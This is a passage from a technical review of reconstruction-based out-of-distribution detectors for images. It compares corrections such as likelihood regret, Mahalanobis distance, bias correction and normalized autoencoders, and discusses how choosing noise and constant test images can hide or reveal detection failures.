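They also tried adapting only the mean and variance that the encoder outputs for the image, using 300 steps instead of 100. This lowered the CIFAR-10 model's AUROC to 0.924 on constant images and 0.922 on noise. They suggest that changing the encoder's weights restricts how far the code of a normal image can move, which keeps its regret low.

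Adapting the decoder as well makes the score unreliable. The CIFAR-10 model's AUROC was then 0.322 on constants and 0.002 on noise, and the Fashion-MNIST model's was 0.989 and 0.001. The Fashion-MNIST model's AUROC on handwritten digits also fell, from 0.988 to 0.124. Xiao and colleagues explain that a decoder that is free to change can overfit any single image, familiar or not, whereas the bottleneck limits how much a new code alone can improve the fit. This does not explain why noise scores lowest. A likely reason is that convolutional networks fit noise much more slowly than smooth images, as experiments by Ulyanov and colleagues showed, so the same number of steps would improve the likelihood of a photograph a lot and that of noise only a little.

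Likelihood regret takes longer to compute than a single pass through the network. Xiao and colleagues report less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one of their likelihood estimates. At 0.3 seconds each, a million images would take about three and a half days on one machine. Results on real images are mixed. With the CIFAR-10 VAE, likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 0.494 to 0.691 on LSUN scenes and from 0.465 to 0.714 on CelebA portraits, but many of these images still go undetected. With the SVHN VAE, it lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.982 to 0.924.

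### Distance between codes

The correction by Denouden and colleagues flags images whose codes are far from those of the training images, even if the reconstruction is good. Let $z$ be the code of an image, and let $m$ and $\Sigma$ be the average and covariance of the training codes. The Mahalanobis distance

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)}$$

measures how far $z$ lies from the average, in units of how much the training codes vary in each direction. The score is a weighted sum of this distance and the reconstruction error. Each weight is one divided by the standard deviation of that term on held-out normal images, so that neither term dominates.

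Xiao and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.431 on constants and 0.983 on noise using this score with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The result on constants is better than the 0.258 from plain likelihood but still worse than chance. With a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC was 0.981 on constants and 1 on noise, and with one trained on SVHN it was 0.818 on constants and 1 on noise.

A linear model suggests why the code distance helps so little on photographs. With a code of 100 numbers, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the training codes averages 100, so a typical photograph is about 10 units from the centre. Suppose brightness accounts for 24% of the variance in CIFAR-10, as the first component does in ImageNet objects, and constant grey images vary only along this direction. The photographs then have a standard deviation of about 6.6 in that direction. A white image is 28 from the centre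 in pixel space, so its code is only about 4 units from the centre. Even the most extreme constant grey image would therefore have a code closer to the centre than those of most photographs.

Saturated colours are different because photographs vary much less in colour than in brightness. If the green–violet contrast has 1.24% of the variance, its standard deviation is about 1.5, and a pure green image lies about 17 units out along it. Xiao and colleagues included such colours in their test images, which may be why the AUROC was close to chance rather than zero. On a test set of greys alone, the AUROC would probably be lower.

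The reconstruction error separates noise from normal images. The bottleneck discards most of the noise, so the code of a noise image can lie close to the centre. The code distance then makes noise look slightly more normal, which would explain why noise scored 0.983 instead of 1.

Zhou's correction, which divides the reconstruction distance by the norm of the input, worked well on classifier features, but the linear model gives little reason to expect the same on pixels. With both quantities measured from the average image, a constant grey image has a ratio of $\sqrt{\rho}$ whatever its brightness, or 0.1 for $\rho = 1\%$. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph with an error of 0.0028 and a variance of 0.06 has a ratio of about 0.22, and noise has a ratio of about 0.98. Noise would therefore remain easy to detect, but constant images would still score as more normal than photographs. The ratio is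 undefined for an image identical to the average, because its norm is zero.

### Correcting for brightness and contrast

Chauhan and colleagues remove the likelihood's preference for black and white pixels by comparing each image with its own best possible score. For a continuous Bernoulli decoder, they calculate the log-likelihood $\log p_{cB}(x;\lambda^*)$ that the pixels would have if the reconstruction were perfect, and subtract it:

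$$\log p^c_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{cB}(x;\lambda^*)$$

A categorical decoder has no such formula, so they measure the bias instead. For each of the 256 brightness levels in each channel, they average over the training images the probability that the decoder gives to that level when it is the correct one. Then, for every pixel of a test image, they subtract the logarithm of the average for that pixel's level in each channel. Both corrections use the trained VAE unchanged.

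On constant images ranging from black to white, the correction flattened the U-shaped curve, so that all greys received about the same reconstruction term. This removes the unfair advantage of black and white images, but also the penalty on mid-grey ones. Before the correction, the badly reconstructed image with pixels of 0.1 and 0.9 had a negative log-likelihood of −0.95 nats per pixel, against 0 for a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey image. Subtracting its best possible value, −1.30, raises its score to 0.35. The mid-grey image stays at 0, so it now looks more normal than the badly reconstructed one. As with squared error, a perfect reconstruction gets the best score whatever the image shows.

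Bias correction therefore cannot be enough to catch constant images that the model reconstructs well. Chauhan and colleagues combine it with contrast stretching, which they apply to both training and test images:

$$x_i' = \min\left(\max\left(0,\ \frac{x_i - P_5}{P_{95} - P_5}\right),\ 1\right)$$

$P_5$ and $P_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the pixel values in the image. After stretching, about 5% of the values are black, 5% are white, and the rest fill the range between them. Stretching was essential for good results, particularly on colour photographs. It helped even when only the test images were stretched and the VAE had been trained on unstretched images.

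In a constant grey image, both percentiles equal the grey level, so the formula divides zero by zero. Neither the description of the method nor the appendices give a rule for this case, and none of the test sets consisted of constant images. The plot of corrected constants shows bias correction without stretching. The outcome would depend on the implementation:

- If the program adds a tiny number to the divisor to prevent an error, every constant grey image becomes black. All of them then get the same score, which depends on how the VAE treats a black image.
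- If it leaves such images unchanged, the VAE can still reconstruct them well.
- If it returns an undefined value, the detector has no score to compare with its threshold.

The divisor is also zero for a grey image with a mark that covers less than 5% of its pixels.

Flat colours usually avoid the problem because the percentiles cover all three channels together, so the divisor is the difference between the highest and lowest channel values. A flat colour with channel values of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 looks grey, but stretching turns it into 0, 0 and 1, which is pure blue. Photographs vary little in colour, so the stretched image might be easier to detect.

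Near-constant images change even more. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on a grey background, the percentiles are about $3.29\sigma$ apart. Dividing by this distance gives the noise the same strength regardless of $\sigma$, apart from the rounding of brightness levels. After clipping, its standard deviation is about 0.28, close to the 0.289 of full-range uniform noise. In the linear model with a 128-number code, noise of 5 brightness levels had an error of 0.0004 and was classified as normal. After stretching, its error would be about 0.074, well above the illustrative threshold of 0.005.

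Stretching turns a grey image with faint noise into strong noise, which detectors catch easily. A uniform grey image and one with weak sensor noise can then get very different scores, even though they look the same to a person. The same amplification might cause false alarms on normal photographs with very low contrast, such as pictures taken in fog.

Stretching hardly changes full-range noise, because its percentiles are already near 0.05 and 0.95. Chauhan and colleagues also tried equalising contrast with ZCA whitening, which gives the colour channels of each image equal variance and removes the correlation between them. Combined with bias correction, whitening scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on noise for all nine training sets. Like stretching, it does not help with constant images of any colour, because they have no variance to equalise.

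Bias correction with stretching takes one pass through the VAE and is 50 to 100 times faster than likelihood regret. For a VAE trained on CelebA, it raised the scores on all test sets except noise from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the corrected scores on real images were still only 0.37–0.66. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is too varied, and VAEs trained on a single class, such as ships or frogs, did better.

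### Raising the error where the model is too good

All the corrections so far leave the reconstructions largely as they are and change how the detector scores them. Yoon and colleagues instead train the autoencoder to reconstruct outliers badly. Their normalized autoencoder treats the reconstruction error as an energy. It has the same density as in their eight-cluster experiment, $p_\theta(x) \propto \exp(-e(x)/T)$, but now they train the network with it. Maximising the likelihood of the training images means following the gradient

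$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta e(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta e(x')\big]\Big)$$

downhill. The first term lowers the error on training images, as in an ordinary autoencoder. The second raises the error on images $x'$ drawn from the model itself. If the model reconstructs grey squares too well, it gives them a high density, so they should turn up among these samples, and training then makes their reconstructions worse.

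Finding such samples is the hard part. Yoon and colleagues start from the decoder manifold, where well-reconstructed images tend to lie. They move a code in small, slightly random steps towards codes whose decoded images have low reconstruction error, then decode the result and take similar steps on the pixels. For CIFAR-10, each sample takes 20 steps in the code and 40 on the pixels.

In tests that held out one MNIST digit at a time, detection depended heavily on where sampling started. Starting from the decoder manifold gave an average AUROC of 0.955. Starting from training images gave 0.679, about the same as a plain autoencoder's 0.677, because the samples never moved far enough from the training data to reach the outliers. Continuing from the previous training step's samples gave 0.682.

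When trained on CIFAR-10, the normalized autoencoder scored 0.963 on constant greys, up from 0.006 for the plain autoencoder with the same architecture, and 1.0 on noise. When trained on ImageNet32, it scored 0.966 on constant greys and 1.0 on noise, and when trained on MNIST, it scored 1.00 on both. It also improved on the plain autoencoder for real images, scoring 0.920 on SVHN, 0.887 on CelebA and 0.819 on Fashion-MNIST after training on CIFAR-10.

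Normalisation alone does not explain the result on constants. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear version with a code at least as long as the input becomes a Gaussian with the same covariance as the training images. This Gaussian would still rank constant greys as normal. Under the same brightness assumptions as before, a white image would have an energy of about 9 in units of $T$, while photographs would average $3{,}072/2 = 1{,}536$. True samples from this Gaussian would almost never be flat, so training would not raise the error on flat images.

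The practical sampling method may make the difference. In theory, a step size of 10 requires random noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5 at each step, but Yoon and colleagues use 0.02 for CIFAR-10. With so little randomness, the steps mostly move towards the images with the lowest reconstruction errors. This search could find grey squares that correct sampling would miss. Yoon and colleagues note that training explicitly suppresses the reconstruction of simple images.

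Training takes longer than for an ordinary autoencoder. One epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 500 seconds, so the paper's 50 epochs would take about seven hours. They follow 120 epochs of ordinary pre-training. On MNIST, an epoch takes 10 minutes on a Tesla V100 GPU. Once trained, the model scores an image in a single pass, as fast as a plain autoencoder.

The method also has more settings that can hurt detection if chosen badly. In tests on the held-out digit 9, a model without pre-training had an AUROC of 0.552, compared with 0.945 after 50 epochs of pre-training. Replacing the spherical code space, in which all codes are the same distance from the origin, with an unrestricted one lowered the AUROC from 0.957 to 0.662. Codes of 32 numbers gave an AUROC of 0.926, while codes of two numbers gave 0.591.

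### Memory modules and tests of the code

Another way to prevent a model from reconstructing outliers is to limit what its decoder can receive. MemAE, which Dong Gong and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with a memory module that stores patterns from the training data. Yoon and colleagues point out that this limit also makes the model worse at reconstructing new normal images, so its reconstruction errors on those images can be large.

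They had no training code for MemAE, so they tested a VQ-VAE, a similarly restricted autoencoder whose code can take only a finite number of values. It averaged 0.736 on held-out digits, somewhat better than the plain autoencoder but far below the normalized one, and scored only 0.272 on 1s. They did not test it on constants or noise. Noise should still have a large error, since a limited set of codes cannot store it. Constants are harder to predict, because a memory that can rebuild varied photographs may well contain flat areas such as clear sky.

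The goodness-of-fit test in *The Signal in the Noise* looks for codes unlike independent Gaussian draws. In principle, it could flag both constant images, which flows map to codes that are too short, and noise images, which they map to codes that are too long. It might also catch some coarse mosaics, whose codes have a normal length but may have unusual patterns.

The test is harder to use with a bottleneck. A flow's code has 3,072 numbers, enough to estimate their variance to within about 2.6%, but a 100-number code allows an estimate only to within about 14%. An autoencoder also discards most of a noise image during encoding, so the code contains little evidence of the noise.

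### Scores for each correction

Xiao and colleagues compared several corrections on the same VAEs. Each cell below gives two AUROCs, the first for constant images of random colours and the second for noise.

| Correction | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on Fashion-MNIST | Trained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity subtraction, PNG | 1 / 0.032 | 1 / 0.453 | 1 / 0.235 |
| Complexity subtraction, JPEG2000 | 1 / 0.054 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.105 |
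| Background likelihood ratio | 0.470 / 1 | 0.775 / 1 | 0.136 / 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance plus reconstruction error | 0.431 / 0.983 | 0.981 / 1 | 0.818 / 1 |
| Likelihood regret, adapting the encoder | 0.974 / 0.994 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Likelihood regret, adapting only the mean and variance | 0.924 / 0.922 | 1 / 0.963 | 1 / 1 |
| Likelihood regret, adapting encoder and decoder | 0.322 / 0.002 | 0.989 / 0.001 | – |

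The next table lists results from other models. These results are not directly comparable with those above or with each other, because the architectures differ and Yoon and colleagues' constant images are all grey. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Source | Model and correction | Trained on | Constant | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà and colleagues | Glow, complexity subtraction | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
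| Serrà and colleagues | PixelCNN++, complexity subtraction | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Normalized autoencoder | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 1.0 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Normalized autoencoder | ImageNet32 | 0.966 | 1.0 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Normalized autoencoder | MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chauhan and colleagues | VAE, bias correction with whitening | CIFAR-10 | – | 1.00 |

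## How the choice of test images hides or reveals the failure

The autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has published AUROCs of 0.006 on constant greys, 0.650 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.175 on SVHN, 0.655 on CelebA and 1.0 on noise. Their average depends heavily on which test sets it includes.

| Test sets | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.50 |
| Without constant greys | 0.62 |
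| Without noise | 0.37 |
| All five, plus two more noise sets that also score 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Without constant greys, plus the two extra noise sets | 0.75 |
| Only the three sets of real images | 0.49 |

Every row uses the same network. All five scores are at least 0.15 away from chance, even though an average of 0.50 is what random scoring would give. The perfect score on noise and the near-zero score on constants almost cancel out, so the average over all five sets is close to the average over the real images alone.

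Merging the test images into one large set doesn't help. The AUROC of a merged set is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images in each set. With 9,000 noise images and 1,000 constant greys, this autoencoder would get

$$0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.006 = 0.90,$$

and still miss practically every grey.

The choice of test sets can also change which detector scores higher. The autoencoder averages 0.50 across all five sets, slightly better than the 0.46 of Glow, an invertible network that Yoon and colleagues trained on the same photographs. On constants and SVHN alone, Glow does better, with an average of 0.32 against 0.09 for the autoencoder.

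A high average can hide a failure on real images too. With likelihood as the score, the VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST averages 0.83 over seven test sets. Five of the seven results are above 0.92, but the result on MNIST digits is 0.201. Subtracting each image's PNG size from its score raises the average only slightly, to 0.85, but it raises the result on digits to 0.946 and lowers the one on noise from 1 to 0.453.

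Leaving out noise can make a correction look better than it is. For the CIFAR-10 VAE, the PNG correction averages 0.86 on the six test sets other than noise, close to likelihood regret's 0.87. When noise is included, the PNG correction's average falls to 0.74, while likelihood regret's rises to 0.89.

### Noise as a standard test

Many papers on OOD detection test on noise because early ones did. Liang and colleagues tested ODIN, their detector for image classifiers, on 10,000 Gaussian noise images, 10,000 uniform noise images and five sets of real images. They took this setup from a 2017 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, whose baseline method flags an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability is low. ODIN uses the same probability, but computes it after slightly altering the image and flattening the classifier's outputs.

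Noise was a hard test for these classifiers. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the baseline accepted 98.2% of uniform noise images and 99.2% of Gaussian ones. ODIN reduced these shares to 0.1% and 1.0%. A classifier does not have to reconstruct the image through a bottleneck, so nothing forces it to give noise a suspicious score, whereas the bottleneck of an autoencoder with a short code is nearly enough by itself to give noise a high reconstruction error.

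Even for classifiers, the two noise sets have a large effect on the average. On the five sets of real images, ODIN lowered this network's average false positive rate from 77% to 51%. With the noise sets included, the average fell from 83% to 36%, almost twice the reduction. Liang and colleagues report each result separately, so readers can check this.

The baseline accepted 98.2% of the uniform noise images, yet its AUROC on them was 0.841. Both figures can be correct because noise images are so alike that their scores lie close together. Here the scores must have been lower than those of most photographs but just above the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold could have rejected nearly all the noise images. Synthetic images of one kind often pass or fail together, so the share flagged at the working threshold is worth reporting alongside the AUROC.

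### What recent benchmarks include

The most common benchmark suite, OpenOOD, uses real images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists its standard test sets. Models trained on CIFAR-10 are tested on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, a set of textures and Places365 scenes. Models trained on ImageNet are tested on five other collections of photographs. Neither list contains noise or constant images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also reports results only on real images.

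Some recent papers still use noise in their tests. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) generates Gaussian noise images for both its CIFAR and its ImageNet tests. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) instead adds noise to CIFAR-100 photographs at five strengths and keeps their class labels, because a classifier should still recognise the object in a noisy photograph. A detector that rejects every noisy image would therefore be wrong on that test.

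Two benchmarks from January 2026 include simple synthetic images as a separate category. *ICONIC-444* has 25 types of synthetic image, with 500 images of each, that imitate camera failures, data corruption and transmission errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tests 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one classifier and groups the test sets as near, far, extreme (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and synthetic. The synthetic sets come from *In or Out?*, by Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein, and include noise and single-colour images.

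Other recent work has moved towards harder photographs. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. No combination of classifier and detector that they tried had a false positive rate below 51%. This set would be of little use for testing a reconstruction-based detector, because its images come from the same source as the normal ones and an autoencoder trained without labels should reconstruct them just as well.

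Real test images can also make a good detector look bad if they show objects from the normal classes. *In or Out?* checked 400 random images from each of several popular test sets for ImageNet and found that 59.5% of those from one version of Places showed an object from an ImageNet class. A perfect detector set to pass 95% of normal images would accept about $0.95 \times 59.5\% = 57\%$ of that set, and those images would all count as errors. Noise and constant images cannot have this problem because they contain no objects.

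### Synthetic unit tests

*In or Out?* therefore uses two kinds of test. One is NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes that the three researchers checked one by one for ImageNet objects. The other is a group of 17 *unit tests*, named after the small checks in software engineering that a working program should always pass. Each unit test has 400 synthetic images of one simple type, with the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet pictures.

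A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 40 of the 400 images (10%). The researchers recommend reporting the number of failed tests next to the NINCO results and leaving the unit tests out of all averages. They argue that a false positive rate of 20% on single-colour images might be very bad, but that averaging would hide much of its significance.

The table gives false positive rates in per cent for two classifiers, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer (ViT). "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. MSP, the baseline, uses the highest class probability as its score. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features, the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer, lie from those of the training images. ViM combines the features with the classifier's outputs.

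| Classifier and score | Black | White | Grey | Single-colour | NINCO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, pretrained, MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.2 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained, ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 41.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 49.6 |
| ConvNeXt, not pretrained, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65.8 |
| ViT, pretrained, ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 | 32.6 |
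| ViT, pretrained, Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |

With the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM is better than the baseline on photographs but accepts every black image. An average would hide this failure even if it included the unit tests. Across the 64 NINCO classes and the black, white and grey tests, ViM would average 44.1% and the baseline 45.1% (lower is better), so ViM would still appear to be the better detector.

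Autoencoders are therefore not the only detectors that accept blank images. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and a variant of it each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. ViM and autoencoders may fail for related reasons, since part of ViM's score is a linear reconstruction error, calculated on features instead of pixels. It measures how much of an image's features lies outside their main directions of variation. Zhou found that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features, which would also make this error smaller. *In or Out?* does not test this explanation.

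The baseline also fails on some simple images. With the ConvNeXt that had no pretraining, it accepted none of the black, white or grey images but 60.5% of those with horizontal stripes. Results depend so much on the pairing of classifier and score that the researchers recommend checking each combination separately.

### Which constant images

The pretrained ConvNeXt with ViM accepts 100% of black images but only 0.5% of images in the broader single-colour test. A benchmark with only the broader test would not have revealed the failure on black images.

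A high AUROC on constant images can hide an autoencoder's failure on black ones. Yoon and colleagues' MNIST autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.934 on constant grey images, although it reproduced a black image well. If 4,000 constant images have grey levels drawn evenly from 0 to 255, about 16 of them are exactly black, and missing all 16 would lower the AUROC by at most 0.004.

Choosing colours at random hides greys even more thoroughly. Xiao and colleagues draw the three channels of each constant image independently, so the chance that all three are equal is 1 in 65,536. A set of 5,000 such images will probably contain no exact grey and only about 25 images whose channels lie within 10 brightness levels of each other. A linear autoencoder trained on photographs should reconstruct greys more easily than other constant images, but this test set has almost none.

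A separate test for black avoids this problem, but it needs only one image per size and file format. All black images of one size are identical, so 400 copies give the same information as one. The detector accepts all of them or none, and the AUROC is the share of normal images with a lower error than the black one. The same applies to white and mid-grey, while random greys and random colours need larger sets.

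The training set also affects the conclusion. Someone who trained Xiao and colleagues' VAE only on Fashion-MNIST might never notice that the same design fails on constant images when trained on CIFAR-10.

### Tuning and reversed scores

Most detectors have adjustable settings, and test images can influence how people choose them. For ODIN, Liang, Li and Srikant considered ten values for how much to flatten the classifier's outputs and 21 for how much to alter each image, or 210 combinations. For each OOD set, they picked the combination that worked best on 1,000 of its images and tested on the rest. Noise images are so alike that tuning on 1,000 of them is almost like tuning on the test images themselves. In use, nobody has 1,000 examples of the next unfamiliar input. According to the paper's appendix, the choice of tuning images made little difference for ODIN, but this may not be true of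 other detectors.

Tuning on a different dataset from the test set is safer, as long as the images are also of a different kind. Uniform and Gaussian noise both have independent pixels, so tuning a detector on uniform noise also tunes it for a test on Gaussian noise. Yoon and colleagues used constant grey images to choose their models for the held-out digit task. This is reasonable for testing on digits, but a good score from those models on grey images would be weak evidence that the method detects constant images.

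Recent papers avoid the problem in several ways. *Representation Trajectories Matters* chooses every setting without using OOD or corrupted images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* treats some of the normal classes as OOD. One of its experiments holds out one, two, three, four or five classes, with ten random selections for each number, which gives 50 practice problems. But these problems contain only ordinary photographs, so settings that work well on them may still fail on a blank image.

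The 2025 paper on logit distributions creates outliers by blending the features of at most 100 normal images and adding random noise. It uses them to choose how many of the classifier's outputs to include in its score, LogitGap. With ImageNet as the normal data, this gave an average false positive rate of 74.92%, only slightly lower than the 75.18% from a fixed rule of using the top 20% of outputs, which requires no outliers.

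Whether high or low reconstruction errors count as suspicious is also a choice. For Yoon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder, treating low errors as suspicious would raise the AUROC from 0.006 to 0.994 on constant images and from 0.175 to 0.825 on SVHN, but lower it from 1.0 to 0 on noise. The average over the five test sets would stay at 0.50. Choosing the better direction for each set after seeing the results would raise the average to 0.82, but no real detector could achieve this, because it would have to know which kind of image was coming before interpreting the score.

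### Camera faults

*In or Out?* tests detectors on black, white and grey images because cameras can malfunction or be blocked. Its results show that many detectors would miss such frames, but it cites no recorded incidents and doesn't show how often cameras produce them.

A covered lens gives a nearly black frame that still contains some sensor noise. If this noise has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, a linear autoencoder with a 128-number code that reproduces the flat part exactly has an error of about 0.00006, less than 1/80 of the illustrative threshold of 0.005. In a fully overexposed frame, every pixel reaches the maximum value, so no noise remains and the image is exactly constant white.

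A frozen camera is a different problem because it keeps sending the same picture. If that picture was normal, its reconstruction error is normal too, and no detector that looks at one image at a time can flag it. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests a similar fault on the eight numbers that describe the state of a simulated lunar lander, replacing each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. The best of eight detectors had an AUROC of 0.697 on these delayed readings, compared with at least 0.998 on added noise and on readings that randomly dropped to zero. The best results for all nine faults average 0.89, which hides the difficulty with delays.

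Comparing successive frames is a simple way to catch a frozen camera. Even if nothing in the scene moves, two frames with independent noise of standard deviation 2 brightness levels have an average squared difference of about 8, while two copies of a frozen frame have a difference of zero. Video compression can remove weak noise and make real frames identical, so the check should raise an alarm only after several repeats.

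*OOD-RL-Bench* also shows why the normal images in a test must be chosen carefully. One detector's scores rose towards the end of an episode even when nothing was wrong. The faults also came late, so it seemed to detect them well. When the researchers compared faulty readings with normal ones from the same time steps, its average AUROC was only 0.539. Comparing faulty camera frames from the night with normal frames from the day would be a similar mistake.

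### A test procedure

To apply these points to a reconstruction-based detector, an evaluator fixes the score, its direction, the code length and the threshold before looking at any unfamiliar image, using only normal images held out from training. The evaluator then tests the detector on real images and on simple synthetic ones, and reports the two groups separately, including the share of images the detector flags for each synthetic type.

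The synthetic images should vary in noise amplitude and block width. To vary the amplitude, one can add noise with a standard deviation of, say, 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 brightness levels to several flat greys. To vary the block width, one can divide the image into squares of different sizes and give each square its own random colour. Unlike the averaging that Serrà and colleagues used, this keeps the contrast the same at every width.

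For a linear autoencoder, one can work out in advance which of these images the bottleneck must catch. An image with $m$ independent block values varies in $m$ directions, and a code of $d$ numbers can keep at most $d$ of them. If the values have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is at least

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{d}{m}\right)$$

when $m$ is larger than $d$, and can be zero otherwise. The table applies this to 32-pixel colour images and a code of 128 numbers. The last column gives the standard deviation above which the expected error must exceed 0.005.

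| Block width | Independent values | Lowest possible error at full contrast | Must exceed 0.005 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 0.080 | 18 levels |
| 2 | 768 | 0.069 | 20 levels |
| 4 | 192 | 0.028 | 31 levels |
| 8 | 48 | 0 | No guarantee |
| 16 | 12 | 0 | No guarantee |
| 32 | 3 | 0 | No guarantee |

Testing only at width 1 covers just the easiest case. At widths of 8 and above, detection depends on what the model has learned, even when the image is a mosaic of 16 brightly coloured squares.

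The detector can also be compared with scores that need no training, such as pixel variance and compressed file size. Yoon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder does add something on real images, scoring 0.650 on Fashion-MNIST against 0.003 for PNG size alone. On noise and constant images, the two scores do about equally well, so a perfect result on noise is no evidence that the autoencoder is better than a file compressor.

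Fixed test sets cannot cover every image that the model might reproduce, so the procedure should also search for such images directly. For each code $z$, measure the error with which the autoencoder reproduces its own decoded image:

$$H(z) = e\big(f_d(z)\big)$$

Bouman and Heskes found their badly shaped digits by mapping this error on a grid of 100 by 100 points, which is enough for a two-number code. For a code of 100 numbers, a grid this fine would have $10^{200}$ points. For longer codes they suggest projected gradient descent, which changes the code in small steps that lower the error and moves it back whenever it leaves an allowed region. The search could start from many random codes and from the codes of black, white and grey images.

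A decoded image with a low error is not necessarily a failure, because it may be a normal image, like the slanted 1 in the experiment. Someone has to look at the images, or at least compare each with the most similar training images. Outliers with low error can appear and disappear during training, so the search for them has to use the exact network that will be deployed. Even if the search finds none, it may have missed some.

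A two-sided threshold flags errors that are unusually low as well as unusually high. If it flags the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of errors on normal images, any constant grey with an error above the lower limit has a larger error than at least 2.5% of the photographs. If a share $g$ of the greys is above that limit, the AUROC is at least $0.025g$. The AUROC for Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder is 0.006, so $g$ is at most 24%, and the two-sided threshold would flag at least 76% of the greys. The ordinary rule flags fewer than 1%. For SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.175, the same argument doesn't guarantee that the two-sided threshold would flag any images.

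To keep the total rate of false alarms at 5%, the upper limit must rise from the 95th to the 97.5th percentile, so the detector misses some images with moderately large errors. Half of the false alarms now come from the normal images that are easiest to reconstruct, probably pictures with a lot of clear sky, snow or plain background. Such pictures can cause false alarms with other scores too. *The Signal in the Noise* found that one part of its test flags images with large areas of constant background, even if they come from the training distribution, and suggests the model's architecture as a possible cause.

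A lower limit on pixel variance catches flat images and flags fewer normal images than the lower limit on reconstruction error, which flags 2.5% of them by design. A rule that flags any image with a standard deviation below 3 brightness levels in every channel would catch all exactly constant images and the covered-lens image, which has 2 levels of noise, but few ordinary photographs.

Some near-constant images pass both rules. Suppose the two limits on the error are 0.0005 and 0.005. In the linear model with a 128-number code, a flat grey image with noise of about 6 to 18 brightness levels has an error between those limits. It also has too much variance for the other rule to reject it.
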